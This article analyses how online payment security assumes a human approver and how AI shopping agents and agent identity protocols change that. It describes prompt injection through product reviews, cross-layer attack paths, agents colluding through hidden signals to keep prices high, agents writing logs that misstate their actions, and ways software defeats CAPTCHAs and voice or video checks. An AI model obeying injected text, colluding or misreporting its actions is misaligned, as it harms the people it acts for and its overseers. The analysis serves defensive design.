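# Securing Transactions with and between AI Agents

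## How online payments are protected, and where this assumes a person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, ordering or paying, towards a goal someone gave it. In one week of February 2026, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions that agents initiated, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mastercard and Visa are piloting agent payments, and the payment company Stripe has developed a protocol with OpenAI that lets agents buy from businesses.

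Shops, banks and card networks protect online payments with a security stack, layers of checks that run from login to dispute handling. They built most of it for a customer who reads what is on a screen and decides. When an AI agent handles the payment, its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) may be asleep, and the counterparty (the other side of the deal) may also be an agent. Researchers, banks and standards bodies disagree about how much of the stack still works under these conditions.

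### Buying a pair of running shoes

A shopper wants running shoes in size 8 and will pay at most £120. She finds a pair for £112 at an online shop where she already has an account.

The first layer is the identity check her bank made years ago, when she opened her account. The bank checked her identity documents and linked the account to a legal name. The shop checked far less, and knows her by an email address and a delivery address. The bank's check assumes that the account belongs to one person, who will be the one using it.

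Next she logs in. This is authentication, which means establishing who or what is making a request. She might type a password or use a passkey stored on her phone. A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only on the site or app she created it for, according to Corbado, a vendor of login software. Strictly, the shop learns only that somebody knows the password or can unlock the phone.

Web servers do not keep track of visitors from one click to the next, so after login the shop gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with every request. The shop treats any request with that string as hers. Banks have tighter limits. The UK's technical rules for payment firms, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, allow at most five minutes without activity once a customer has logged in to a payment account, presumably in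 case the customer has walked away and left the screen open.

The shop also tries to determine whether the visitor is human. Bot filters use signals such as the visitor's network address and pointer movements, and sometimes set a puzzle. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, reports that websites are blocking bots more and more aggressively to stop data scraping and abuse. A crude filter only separates people from machines and treats all machines as a problem.

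Before paying, the shopper opens a budgeting app to see whether she can afford the shoes. The app needs to read her bank transactions, but giving it her bank password would be unwise. Instead, the app sends her to the bank's own site, where she logs in, reads what the app is asking for and clicks to approve. The bank then issues the app an access token, a digital credential that lets software use a service without the user's password. The token has a scope, which specifies the kinds of action it permits. In this case, the app can read transactions but not make payments. Deciding whether a party may do what it asks is called authorization, as distinct from authentication. Most access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. An ordinary scope specifies a type of action but not its purpose, so a scope for making payments would cover gift cards as well as shoes.

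According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), payment firms in the UK and the EU must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. The payer has to produce two of the three kinds of proof listed in the Austrian regulator FMA's *Information on Strong Customer Authentication*: something only the user knows, such as a password; something only the user possesses, such as a phone; and something that belongs to the user's body, such as a fingerprint. The UK rules add dynamic linking for remote payments because, according to FCA guidance, these carry a higher risk of fraud. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and must generate an authentication code specific to both. If the shop changes £112 to £118 after the payer has approved, the code is void.

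For cards, the usual machinery is 3-D Secure, a protocol that lets the shop and the bank that issued the card exchange data about a purchase. Its purpose, in the words of EMVCo, the technical body that maintains it, is to verify that the buyer "is the legitimate user of the card". The exchange goes like this:

1. The shop sends the issuing bank details of the transaction, the payment method and the device.
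2. The bank, or a contractor, scores the risk.
3. If the risk looks low, the purchase goes through with no further step, which the industry calls the frictionless flow. If it looks high, the bank challenges the shopper, for example with a one-time passcode or a fingerprint prompt in her banking app.
4. The bank's server produces a cryptographic value, which the shop attaches to its payment request as a sign that the check took place, as Chargebacks911's *Fraud Prevention Knowledge Guide* describes.

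The scoring in the second step is itself a layer of protection. Outseer's *What Is 3-D Secure Authentication?* lists among the inputs the device, the network address, the amount, the customer's history and typing speed. According to Paynetworx, another vendor, the bank checks whether it recognises the device, whether the amount is typical and whether the location makes sense. If the score is good, the shopper may not need any contact with her bank. Tagada's *What Is 3D Secure 2.0?* puts the share of these "frictionless" payments at 85 to 95% for merchants that have optimised their set-up. This is a vendor's figure and covers only those merchants, but it means that in many purchases the bank infers who the shopper is from her habits, without asking her anything.

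A week later, she finds the shoes too tight and returns them for a refund. If she had instead found a purchase on her statement that she did not recognise, she would have disputed it with her bank, and the outcome would have depended on records of login times, device details, the order and the result of the 3-D Secure check. If that check succeeds, liability for fraud moves from the shop to the card issuer, according to Tagada. The records are persuasive because people use websites by clicking buttons and submitting forms, actions which South writes "represent a clear, auditable grant of intent".

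| Layer | What it checks | Where it relies on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Documents match a legal name | One human stands behind the account |
| Login | Password, passkey or phone | Only the customer has them |
| Session | The browser holds the right cookie | Whoever logged in is still there |
| Bot filter | The visitor behaves like a human | Customers are people; software is suspect |
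| Access token | The token is valid and its scope covers the request | Somebody read the consent screen |
| Payment approval | Proof of identity, exact amount, payee | The payer sees the details and agrees to them |
| Fraud score | Device, place and amount fit the past | A person's habits are fairly steady |
| Dispute record | Who logged in, what they approved | Approving something means wanting it |

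The bank received the amount, £112, and the name of the shop, and the shop received an order. The shopper's £120 limit, her size and her intention to buy running shoes stayed in her head. She enforced these requirements herself by checking the screen before she pressed the button.

South argues more generally that security for online commerce largely presupposes that a person interacts directly and consents at the moment of the transaction. Mills takes much the same view of British finance, arguing that under its rules the customer initiates, the firm authenticates and the transaction follows, and that the payments rulebook was written with a human approver in mind. Both views are interpretations of designs and rules, and the text of the UK rules supports them. For example, the duty to make the payer aware of the amount has no obvious meaning if the payer is not present.

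Existing protections make some allowance for absent payers. According to the payment company Verifone, 3-D Secure includes a flow for cases where the cardholder is not directly involved, such as confirming that the account behind a subscription is still valid. The UK rules also let a payer approve a batch of payments at once, with a code specific to the total and the payees. But in these cases the payer has already decided whom to pay, unlike a shopper who has a £120 limit but no particular shop in mind.

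The UK government has committed to revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write its own rules, according to the Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The Treasury also acknowledges that the UK's main payment regulations predate the development of AI, and asks whether their provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents.

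### What a signature proves

Most proposals for securing agents' payments lean on two mathematical tools, hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function H turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash, but even a small change, such as £112 to £118, gives one that looks unrelated. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two different messages that share a hash. A bank that keeps H(order) can therefore check later whether a given order matches the original exactly.

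A digital signature connects a message to a key. The shopper's phone generates a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the phone computes

s = Sign(private key, H(m)).

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s). The answer is "valid" only if the matching private key produced s for exactly that message.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed that exact message. It doesn't show when they signed unless the message includes a date. A copy verifies as well as the original, so payment systems add a number or code that works only once; UK rules require banks to accept each authentication code only once. Corbado describes a signature over transaction details as strong evidence that the payer consented. That is reasonable for a shopper who has just read "£112" above the fingerprint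 prompt, but the signature would be just as valid if she hadn't read it. This matters for mandates, the signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol relies on.

### When an agent does the shopping

Suppose the shopper tells an AI assistant to find running shoes in size 8 for at most £120 and buy them. She has now delegated, which means giving another party the authority to act for her within limits. (If the assistant passes part of the job to further agents, the result is a delegation chain.)

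One advantage of using the assistant is that her price limit is now written down. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) contrasts a person browsing, who may have only a loose or unspoken goal, with an agent that calls a platform's programming interface, or API, and supplies an explicit constraint such as a maximum price. But the limit is in the assistant's instructions, where the bank and the shop cannot see it. EMVCo (2026) has drafted a framework that would record it in the payment system, through shared services where participants could register and look up what the consumer authorised. The framework is a consultation draft, and no participant has to adopt it yet, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes.

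How much the person is still involved varies a good deal. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the agent only recommends, and the shopper checks out herself, so the stack works as before. At Level 1, the agent carries out types of transaction she approved in advance, within strict limits, and refers exceptions to her. At Level 2, it buys on its own within a policy that she reviews from time to time. At Level 3, she sets broad goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions. From Level 2 upwards, there is normally no one at the checkout to notice a mistake, such as shoes in the wrong size.

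Sellers use agents too. Many shops already have an assistant that shoppers can ask which shoes suit flat feet, and it recommends a pair and perhaps offers a discount. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which assistants on the seller's side improved sales and reduced returns. The shopper still logs in, reads the total and approves it, so the assumption of a person holds in every row of the table. But the payment layers check only the buyer, and none of them can settle whether the shop must honour a refund that its assistant promised without anyone's permission.

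An agent can use a conventional website in two ways. A browser agent looks at the page and operates its buttons and forms as a person would, in either the shopper's session or its own. Alternatively, an agent can call an API with an access token, which lets the site identify the caller as software. In both cases, bot filters and fraud-scoring systems have to assess a visitor whose clicks and timing come from a machine and whose network address may belong to a data centre. If the bank sends a challenge, the agent has to stop and get the shopper to answer it, unless it has a way to answer for her.

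When an agent deals with another agent, there may be no shop page at all. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for studying such markets. In it, a customer's assistant agent searches a catalogue, sends text messages to businesses and pays, while a business's service agent replies and sends order proposals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one language model plays the buyer and another the seller, and they haggle over real consumer products. Outside experiments, agents can exchange such messages through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the shoes never arrive, the evidence is a transcript between two programs, plus whatever each principal told its agent beforehand.

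Any agent that shops must read text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, meaning text from a third party that an AI model treats as an instruction. A language model receives its principal's request, the web pages it opens and the messages it gets from others as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but the model still has to judge from language which words are instructions. For example, a shoe review might end with a line asking any AI reader to answer in rhyme. A shopper who had asked her assistant for a price comparison would then get it in rhyme, because the assistant mistook a sentence on a page it was supposed to read for a request. If the sentence concerned which shoes to buy or where to send the money, the assistant would become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority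 that someone else has tricked into using it for them. Signatures do not prevent this. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains that they do not protect the context in which the model reasons, and product descriptions are part of that context.

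## The argument that AI agents break this protection, and the case against it

The argument that agents undermine the security stack has four steps:

1. Several layers work only if a person is there to read and decide. When an agent handles the payment, nobody is.
2. Text that an agent reads can change its decisions, and strangers write much of that text.
3. An agent can pass its authority to other agents, tools and services that neither its principal nor the bank has checked.
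4. Therefore every check can pass while the transaction is not what the principal wanted.

The conclusion is easy to defend because it is only a claim that this can happen, which was already true before agents. When a fraudster phones a bank customer, poses as the bank and talks her into moving her savings, the customer makes the payment herself, with her own phone and fingerprint. The argument therefore matters only if agents make such payments more common, more costly or harder to reverse, and its four steps do not show that they do.

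### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) comes closest to stating step 1. The report, which grew out of a workshop of industry and academic researchers, lists five assumptions that agents will probably break: humans make the critical decisions, users and systems behave in familiar patterns, control is centralised, trusted systems are clearly separated from untrusted ones, and logs are reliable. In the shoe purchase, the fraud score depends on familiar patterns and the dispute record depends on reliable logs. If an agent writes its own log, the log may not match what the agent did.

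The list is the judgement of three experts, one of whom works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. It isn't based on measurements of agents. Nichols and colleagues also concede that modern software was already hard to predict and that skilled attackers already tamper with logs. In their view, agents make both problems worse, so the difference is one of degree.

Step 2 is a main concern of *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The brief considers the parts of an agent separately. The model and its harness (the software that manages prompts, memory and tools) fail in ways that are hard to predict and that traditional security does not handle. Conventional controls that allow or block an action are suited to the agent's environment and its access to tools. The association therefore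 accepts the argument for the model and harness, but not for the environment and tool access.

The brief also repeats a rule of thumb that an agent is most at risk of leaking private data when it has access to such data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. One proposed defence is never to let an agent do all three at once. This looks hard to apply to a shopping agent, which needs an address and a means of payment, has to read product pages, and has to send an order. Its developer would have to split the job between several agents or severely restrict one of the three abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such restrictions make agents less useful.

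*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) goes beyond step 3. It proposes a new field, multi-agent security, for threats that arise or grow when agents interact. Its central claim is that securing each agent separately does not secure the system they form. For example, two sellers' agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking messages and keep the price of running shoes high. Neither agent would have exceeded its permissions, and a check on either one would find nothing.

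Much of this concerns the future. The abstract begins with agents that "will soon interact across internet platforms", and Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, notes that most current multi-agent systems still belong to a single actor. But Schroeder de Witt also claims that most current deployments let agents use the login of a person or an existing service. When such agents pass tasks along a chain, investigators may be unable to tell which one acted. The paper does not count these deployments, though a survey of companies could.

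Mao and colleagues, whose levels of autonomy appeared earlier, cover all four steps. They collected 142 works and looked for attacks that cross layers. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there, which turns step 4 into a search procedure. They found twelve attack paths. In one, injected text leads an agent to sign a payment with a valid signature. In another, the agent decides correctly, but a compromised tool then changes the payment details. They mark three of the twelve as more speculative because few works demonstrate them directly.

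The survey also finds that no existing protocol covers all five of its concerns: the integrity of the agent, authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. This doesn't count heavily against the protocols, since payment protocols aren't generally designed to stop market manipulation. The survey also concentrates on payments through blockchains and APIs and excludes traditional payment systems, so it offers little evidence about how a card network would handle an agent's purchases.

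### Can security be separated from alignment?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, focuses more on what agents would need than on what they break. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes agents that make contracts with one another at scale and without intermediaries. This requires alignment (the agent follows its principal's preferences), intelligence (it is capable enough for the task) and coordination (it can deal with others whose aims compete with its own). The thesis states, "We believe we can decouple Coordination from Intelligence and Alignment", and adds that researchers could make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. The decoupling claim appears in both the first version, from November 2025, and the February 2026 revision.

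Let T be the set of transactions that a policy permits, and W the set that the principal would want. A wallet that enforces the policy blocks every payment outside T, even if the agent is incompetent or hostile, provided the agent cannot alter the wallet or the policy. To that extent, the separation works. However, the wallet allows unwanted payments that the policy permits, which are those in T and not in W. If the policy is "running shoes, size 8, at most £120", then T includes a £119 pair that is worth £50, and a hostile agent can pick that pair every time.

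Adding conditions shrinks T, but someone first has to find out what the shopper wants and write it down. That work is a good part of what ARIA means by alignment. The first component in ARIA's design turns "fuzzy user requirements" into a security policy, and in its thesis ARIA asks how to avoid losing control of an agent with a badly specified goal. Yet ARIA expects to concentrate on two other components, one for negotiation and one that turns a finished policy into a protocol. Most of the effort will go into enforcing T, even though ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) promises, for £49.8 million, secure interaction "while respecting the preferences of their users".

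It is also hard to do without intelligent agents. ARIA wants agents that choose security protocols for themselves and eventually invent new ones. A weak agent can run a protocol that a human expert has chosen for it, but if it chooses for itself, it may pick the wrong protocol and then execute it flawlessly. A protocol between two agents protects each from the other, but it does not protect their principals if both agents are misaligned and cooperate against them. One of ARIA's own worries is that agents that know cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans".

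The modest version of the claim holds up. Engineers can build spending limits, escrow and proofs of delivery without waiting for better-aligned models, and these cap what a bad agent can lose, but they do not ensure that its purchases are good ones. A fair test would give agents weak models or hostile goals, measure whether losses stay under the cap, and ask the principals whether they would have made the purchases themselves. ARIA plans a competition in which red teams attack working agents, but it will not open until early 2027, according to the *Scaling Trust* programme page.

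### The case that this is nothing new

Companies have let other people spend their money for centuries. A purchasing employee gets a card with a limit, needs a second signature for large orders, and cannot approve her own invoices. Salespeople flatter, mislead and occasionally bribe her. Trading algorithms place orders too fast for anyone to approve each one, so brokers cap the size and total value of the orders and keep a switch that stops all of them. Programs run payrolls at night through their own logins, called service accounts. In each case the company limits what the employee or program can do and checks the results afterwards, so it does not need to know anyone's intentions.

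Mao and colleagues accept part of this. Autonomous payment is not new, they write, and researchers were designing secure payment schemes for software agents long before language models. What they consider new is its combination with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks in ordinary language. Setting the precedents beside the first three steps of the argument supports them:

| Who or what spends | Is a person there at the time? | Can strangers' text change the decision? | Does it pass authority on? |
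|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing employee | Yes, though not the principal | Yes, through persuasion or fraud | Seldom, and mostly to colleagues |
| Trading algorithm with fixed rules | No | Hardly, since it mostly reads prices | No |
| Service account | No | Not unless the software has a flaw | Sometimes, to known systems |
| Shopping agent at Level 2 or 3 | No | Yes | Possibly, to agents nobody has checked |

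An employee is the closest match to an AI agent, but three differences matter. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, which deters them from cheating. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas copies of one model tend to react alike. And a company has people who set limits and audit purchases, while someone using an agent for household shopping has to do this herself, which is roughly the work she wanted to delegate.

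The second part of the objection is that existing tools still solve the problems they were built for. Encryption still hides messages from eavesdroppers, and a signature still shows that someone with the key signed. Even the people who argue that agents break this protection mostly recommend familiar tools. Schroeder de Witt expects multi-agent security to build on encryption, access control and the 1975 principle of least privilege (give each party only the access its task requires). Schmidt Sciences considers strengthening the infrastructure that agents already use more practical than replacing it, and expects market forces to solve some of the problems.

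The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL that applies this approach extensively. CaMeL converts the principal's request into a program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that violate a policy. A sentence in a shoe review therefore cannot add a payment to the plan. This is a conventional control in a new setting, and it weakens step 2 considerably. It does not eliminate step 2, because the agent still has to choose shoes based on what reviews and descriptions claim, and a false claim can change the choice.

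Perhaps protection need not be that good. Suppose an agent makes an unwanted purchase with probability p, the shopper recovers a share r of the money through refunds, and a cap limits each purchase to c. Her expected loss per purchase is then at most

p × (1 − r) × c.

With invented but not absurd figures of 1% for p, 80% for r and £120 for c, this comes to 24 pence. Many people would pay that to avoid spending an evening comparing shoes. Card networks already work this way, tolerating some fraud and paying for it out of fees.

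This is the best argument on the sceptical side, and it may well be right for small card purchases. But its figures could be wrong for two reasons. First, errors may not be independent. If a million shoppers each make one purchase using agents built on the same model, the formula gives an expected loss of £240,000. If one piece of text fools every copy on the same day, the loss is £24 million, even with the same refund rate. Mao and colleagues consider this shared weakness underappreciated, and point out that limits on individual agents cannot prevent harm that arises from many permitted actions together. Second, refunds require an intermediary who can take the money back. In a payment system without one, or in the intermediary-free market that ARIA hopes for, r could fall to whatever share the seller chooses to return.

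### Three things "breaks" can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "breaks" to mean three different faults, each of which requires different evidence and a different remedy.

A check may give the wrong result. The bank's fraud score might flag a customer's agent as a thief, or clear a thief's agent because it imitates the customer's habits. Nichols and colleagues' warning about behaviour patterns concerns this kind of error. The check is failing if the score's error rate is clearly higher for purchases by agents than for purchases by people. If retraining the score on agents' purchases closes the gap, the fault was real but an ordinary maintenance problem.

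A check may also correctly confirm something that no longer matters, such as a valid signature on a total that nobody read. Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* identifies the emerging danger as agents that stay within their permissions but still produce results the user does not accept. This view would be supported if users rejected agents' purchases that had passed every check more often than purchases they made themselves. The comparison is essential because people also return things they chose carefully. If the two rates are similar, the existing checks are still good enough. A laboratory experiment can show that a seller's text leads an agent to a bad purchase, and how often it does so in that set-up, but only records from shops and banks can show how often this happens to customers.

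Finally, there may be no check at all. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, which then asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move funds, but it has to know that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper has to know that it came from an authorised payer. According to O'Reilly, these checks belong to a layer that "today's stack doesn't really have". A published standard that lets the bank verify the whole chain would be enough to refute the claim that no check exists. But a standard protects shoppers only if banks adopt it, so showing that shoppers are safe also requires evidence of what banks and agent developers actually run.

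## Design analysis: proving who or what is on the other end

When an agent asks an online shop for a page of running shoes, the shop needs to know which software is calling and for whom. South treats these as separate tasks. The agent has to authenticate as software, and the user has to authenticate as a person and show what she has delegated. Reading the designs shows what each check would prove if everyone implemented it correctly, but not how many shops use the checks or how often thieves get past them.

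### Honest agents and fake humans

*Everyone's building AI agents*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by former US cyber policy official Devin Lynch, describes two sides of the problem. Honest agents need credentials that were designed for people, and attackers can use AI to pass as people.

Many users deal with the first problem by giving the agent their password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as a common pattern and says it creates gaps in accountability. If the shopper's assistant logs in as her and orders the wrong size, the shop's records show only that she ordered it. The same happens when an agent runs on her laptop under her user account.

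The second problem concerns checks meant to admit only humans. A CAPTCHA sets a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for software, so it becomes less useful as software improves. A voice check compares a caller's voice with a recording held by the bank, and an attacker can try a synthetic copy of the customer's voice. A remote identity check requires a new customer to photograph a document and film her face, and an attacker can try to replace the camera feed with generated video. Lynch claims that one operator could run a hundred synthetic employees for the cost of one real salary. He gives no calculation for this and no test results for any of the three checks.

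A useful test would have to count attempts as well as successes. If software passes a check with probability p, and the site allows n independent attempts, it gets in at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that solves one puzzle in five has a 67% chance of getting through if it is allowed five tries. Its low score on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a site allowing retries is safe. A bank that locks the account after two failed voice checks is better protected, but it will also lock out some customers with colds. The test would also have to cover the whole check as deployed, since many sites also use the visitor's network address and behaviour.

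Even a perfect test for whether a visitor is human would not solve the shop's problem, because it would block the legitimate assistant along with the thief's bot. The shop needs a way for legitimate software to identify itself.

### Three ways to arrive at a shop

An agent that logs in as the user needs no cooperation from the shop. It also avoids restrictions that apply only to software. South points out that agents operating a visual interface bypass the authorization controls built for APIs. The read-only limit on the budgeting app's token, for example, does nothing to an agent that is clicking around in the customer's own logged-in session, where the payment button works. (Amazon has complained that Comet, the AI browser made by Perplexity, did not identify itself when shopping on its site.)

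An agent can instead use the ordinary website and attach a signature to each request. Web Bot Auth takes this approach. It is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's draft protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), explains why older methods fall short. Any program can copy the name another program puts in its requests, and network addresses on cloud platforms pass from one tenant to the next. A secret password would work, but an agent that visits the whole web would need to arrange one with every site.

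The third route is an interface made for agents, such as an API or an MCP server. It lets the shop identify both the software and the customer, and permit some actions while refusing others. But the shop has to build and maintain the interface, and a credential does not always identify its holder. South criticises a registration method used with MCP that lets any program sign itself up with a server and receive credentials, leaving the server with large numbers of anonymous clients.

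| | Logs in as the user | Signs its requests | Uses an interface for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop learns | Which customer's account it is | Which web address vouches for the software | Which client it is, and usually which customer |
| What the shop can restrict | Only what it restricts for customers | Access and request rate for each agent | Individual actions |
| Main weakness | The agent looks like the customer | The signature does not identify the customer | The shop has to build it, and registration may be open to anyone |

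The routes can be combined. When a signed request arrives within a customer's logged-in session, the signature identifies the software and the session identifies the account, but neither proves that the customer asked this software to use this account.

### One signed request, step by step

HTTP Message Signatures is a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth adds rules about which parts an agent must sign and where a website finds the key. Suppose the shopping assistant's developer owns assistant.example and the shop is at shoes.example.

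1. The developer generates a private and a public key, and publishes the public key in a file at a reserved address on assistant.example.
2. The assistant prepares a request for the shoe page and adds a field called Signature-Agent, which contains the address https://assistant.example.
3. It assembles the text to be signed. In the minimal version this consists of the shop's domain name, the Signature-Agent field, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, a hash that identifies the public key, and a label marking the signature as Web Bot Auth.
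4. It signs this text with the private key and sends the request, the signature and a list of what the signature covers.
5. The shop reads the address in Signature-Agent and downloads the key file from it over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the hash.
6. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, verifies the signature and checks that it has not expired. It then applies its own policy, which may still be to refuse.

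The fifth step makes the address evidence of who sent the request, because anyone can write assistant.example in a request, but only someone who controls that site can publish a key there. Shops must also store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on his own site, let the shop store it, and then sign a request that names assistant.example. A shop that looked up the key by its hash alone would find the attacker's key, verify the signature and attribute the request to the wrong company.

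Unlike an arbitrary page, a reserved address on a domain represents the domain's owner. The draft also lets agents name other addresses. On a site that hosts pages for many people, such an address may show only that someone controls one page.

Replay is a weak point. The minimal signature covers the shop's domain but not the page, the type of request or its contents, so an attacker who obtains a signed request can reuse its signature for any request to that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which could still give an attacker hours to place orders. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the signature in transit, so a leak is more likely to come from the shop's logs or the intermediaries that handle its traffic.

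Agents can limit the damage by signing more of each request. If the signature covers the page and the request type, one made for viewing shoes won't work at the checkout. Adding a hash of the contents prevents anyone from changing size 8 to size 9. The draft makes these additions optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and hashing every request body would slow agents down. To stop the same request from being replayed, the agent includes a nonce, a value meant for one use. The shop remembers each nonce until the signature expires and refuses a second request that carries it. Web Bot Auth also makes the nonce optional, though a shop may ask for one.

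If a thief steals the private key, the developer can only remove the public key from the file and wait for shops to refresh their saved copies. Until a shop does, it will continue to accept the stolen key. The draft defines no way to notify shops.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this scheme for shopping and is stricter about replay. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, explains in *Securing agentic commerce* that agents using Visa's protocol must include a nonce. The signature in its sample request covers both the shop's domain and the page, and expires after an hour. Visa also decides which agents to approve. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop or its traffic provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent states whether it intends to browse or buy, sends data on whether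 its user already has an account with the shop, and can include payment details.

### What a valid identity leaves open

In Meunier and Major's protocol, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

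According to its documentation, Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets merchants check that an agent is legitimate and that the user has allowed it to act. The registry supports the first claim to the extent that Visa vets agents well. The second depends on who signs. In the exchange VentureBeat describes, the agent signs with its own key, so the signature shows that an approved agent claims to have the user's permission. The signature will be just as valid if the agent is mistaken about that permission.

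The shoe purchase could still go wrong in at least three ways after the shop has verified the assistant. In the first, an instruction injected into a product review makes the assistant order a different pair. The key has not leaked and the software is the developer's own, but a stranger is now directing it. Tools that check which program is running before giving it an identity would not detect this, because the program is the right one and the attack is in the text it has read.

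In the second case, the assistant works as its developer intended, but the developer earns commission from one brand and has tuned the assistant to favour it. Proof of identity helps somewhat, since a shopper or regulator who discovers the bias knows whom to blame, but it doesn't reveal the bias at the checkout.

In the third case, nobody has interfered with anything. The shopper wrote "size 8", meaning a British 8, and the assistant bought an American 8, so she has the wrong shoes even though every signature is correct. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the general point that the web's new identity layer will let a site identify who is making a request but not determine whether to accept it. An agent may add a signed description of its intent to a request, as Visa's protocol requires. Here the description would record the assistant's intention to buy an American 8, which matches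 the purchase, so it would not reveal the mistake.

An agent's identity is still worth checking because it lets a shop recognise an assistant that has behaved well for months, limit one that sends too many requests, and find the company responsible for a fault. These benefits depend on reputation and on someone being able to impose consequences, so they are weakest for new agents.

### Checking the seller's agent

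The shopper has the same problem in reverse. If she is chatting with an assistant on shoes.example, her browser has checked the site's certificate, so she knows the conversation comes through the shop's domain, but not whether the shop has authorised the assistant to offer 20% off. If an assistant contacts her through a messaging app and merely claims to represent the shop, she should go to the shop's site and start again there.

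When her agent deals directly with a seller's agent over A2A, it can begin with an Agent Card, a file in which an agent publishes its name, provider, skills, contact address and accepted login methods. A card can also carry a digital signature. A careful buyer's agent would download the card from a domain its principal already trusts, verify any signature with a key it has reason to believe belongs to the seller, and send messages only to the address on the card.

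The procedure proves little without a trusted starting point. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the shop's, publish a card there and sign it with his own key. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that its claims, such as "authorised dealer", are true. The card is also untrusted text, so a buyer's agent that passes it to a language model risks prompt injection before the conversation has begun.

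*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card with a confusingly similar name, the "Signature Agent Card", for the other side of the transaction. An agent that visits websites would use it to publish its purpose, its keys and how often it expects to send requests.

A buyer's agent that never passes on a password has less to lose when it misjudges a seller. This protection works even if the buyer doesn't know who the seller's agent is. NIST warns that passwords could be collected through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets software ask a user for more information partway through a task. MCP's own rules advise against using the feature for sensitive information.

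### Bot filters when customers send bots

Blocking all automation made sense when few customers used it. In a hypothetical example, a shop receives a million visits, 1,000 of them from fraudulent bots. It detects and blocks every automated visit.

| | Few honest agents | Many honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent bots | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest agents | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| Visits blocked | 4,000 | 26,000 |
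| Share of blocks that hit fraud | 25% | About 4% |

The filter detects bots as well as before and stops the same 1,000 frauds, but it now turns away 25 honest visitors for each fraudulent one. Blocking is worthwhile only if a fraudulent visit costs the shop more than 25 times what an honest agent's visit earns it, up from three times before. If an honest visit is worth £2 on average, the break-even loss per fraudulent visit rises from £6 to £50.

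Behavioural fraud scores become less useful in the same way. They weight a signal by how much more common it is among thieves than among honest visitors. With 3,000 honest agents, machine-like clicking appears in 0.3% of honest visits and in every fraudulent one, so it is 333 times as common among thieves. With 25,000 honest agents, it appears in 2.5% of honest visits and is only 40 times as common among thieves. It is still useful evidence, but nearly nine-tenths weaker. Other signals may lose less of their value. For example, a new delivery address on an old account is as unusual when an agent enters it as when a person does.

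Visa's documentation describes merchants as having to choose between blocking valuable business and accepting unverified agents. Signatures give the shop a third option. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 honest agents sign their requests and the shop admits all valid signers. It now blocks 6,000 visits, of which about 17% are fraudulent, compared with 4% when it blocks every agent. This assumes that no fraudulent bots sign. If 400 of them publish a key on a new domain and sign their requests, the shop admits them, and the fraudulent share of blocked visits falls to about 11%.

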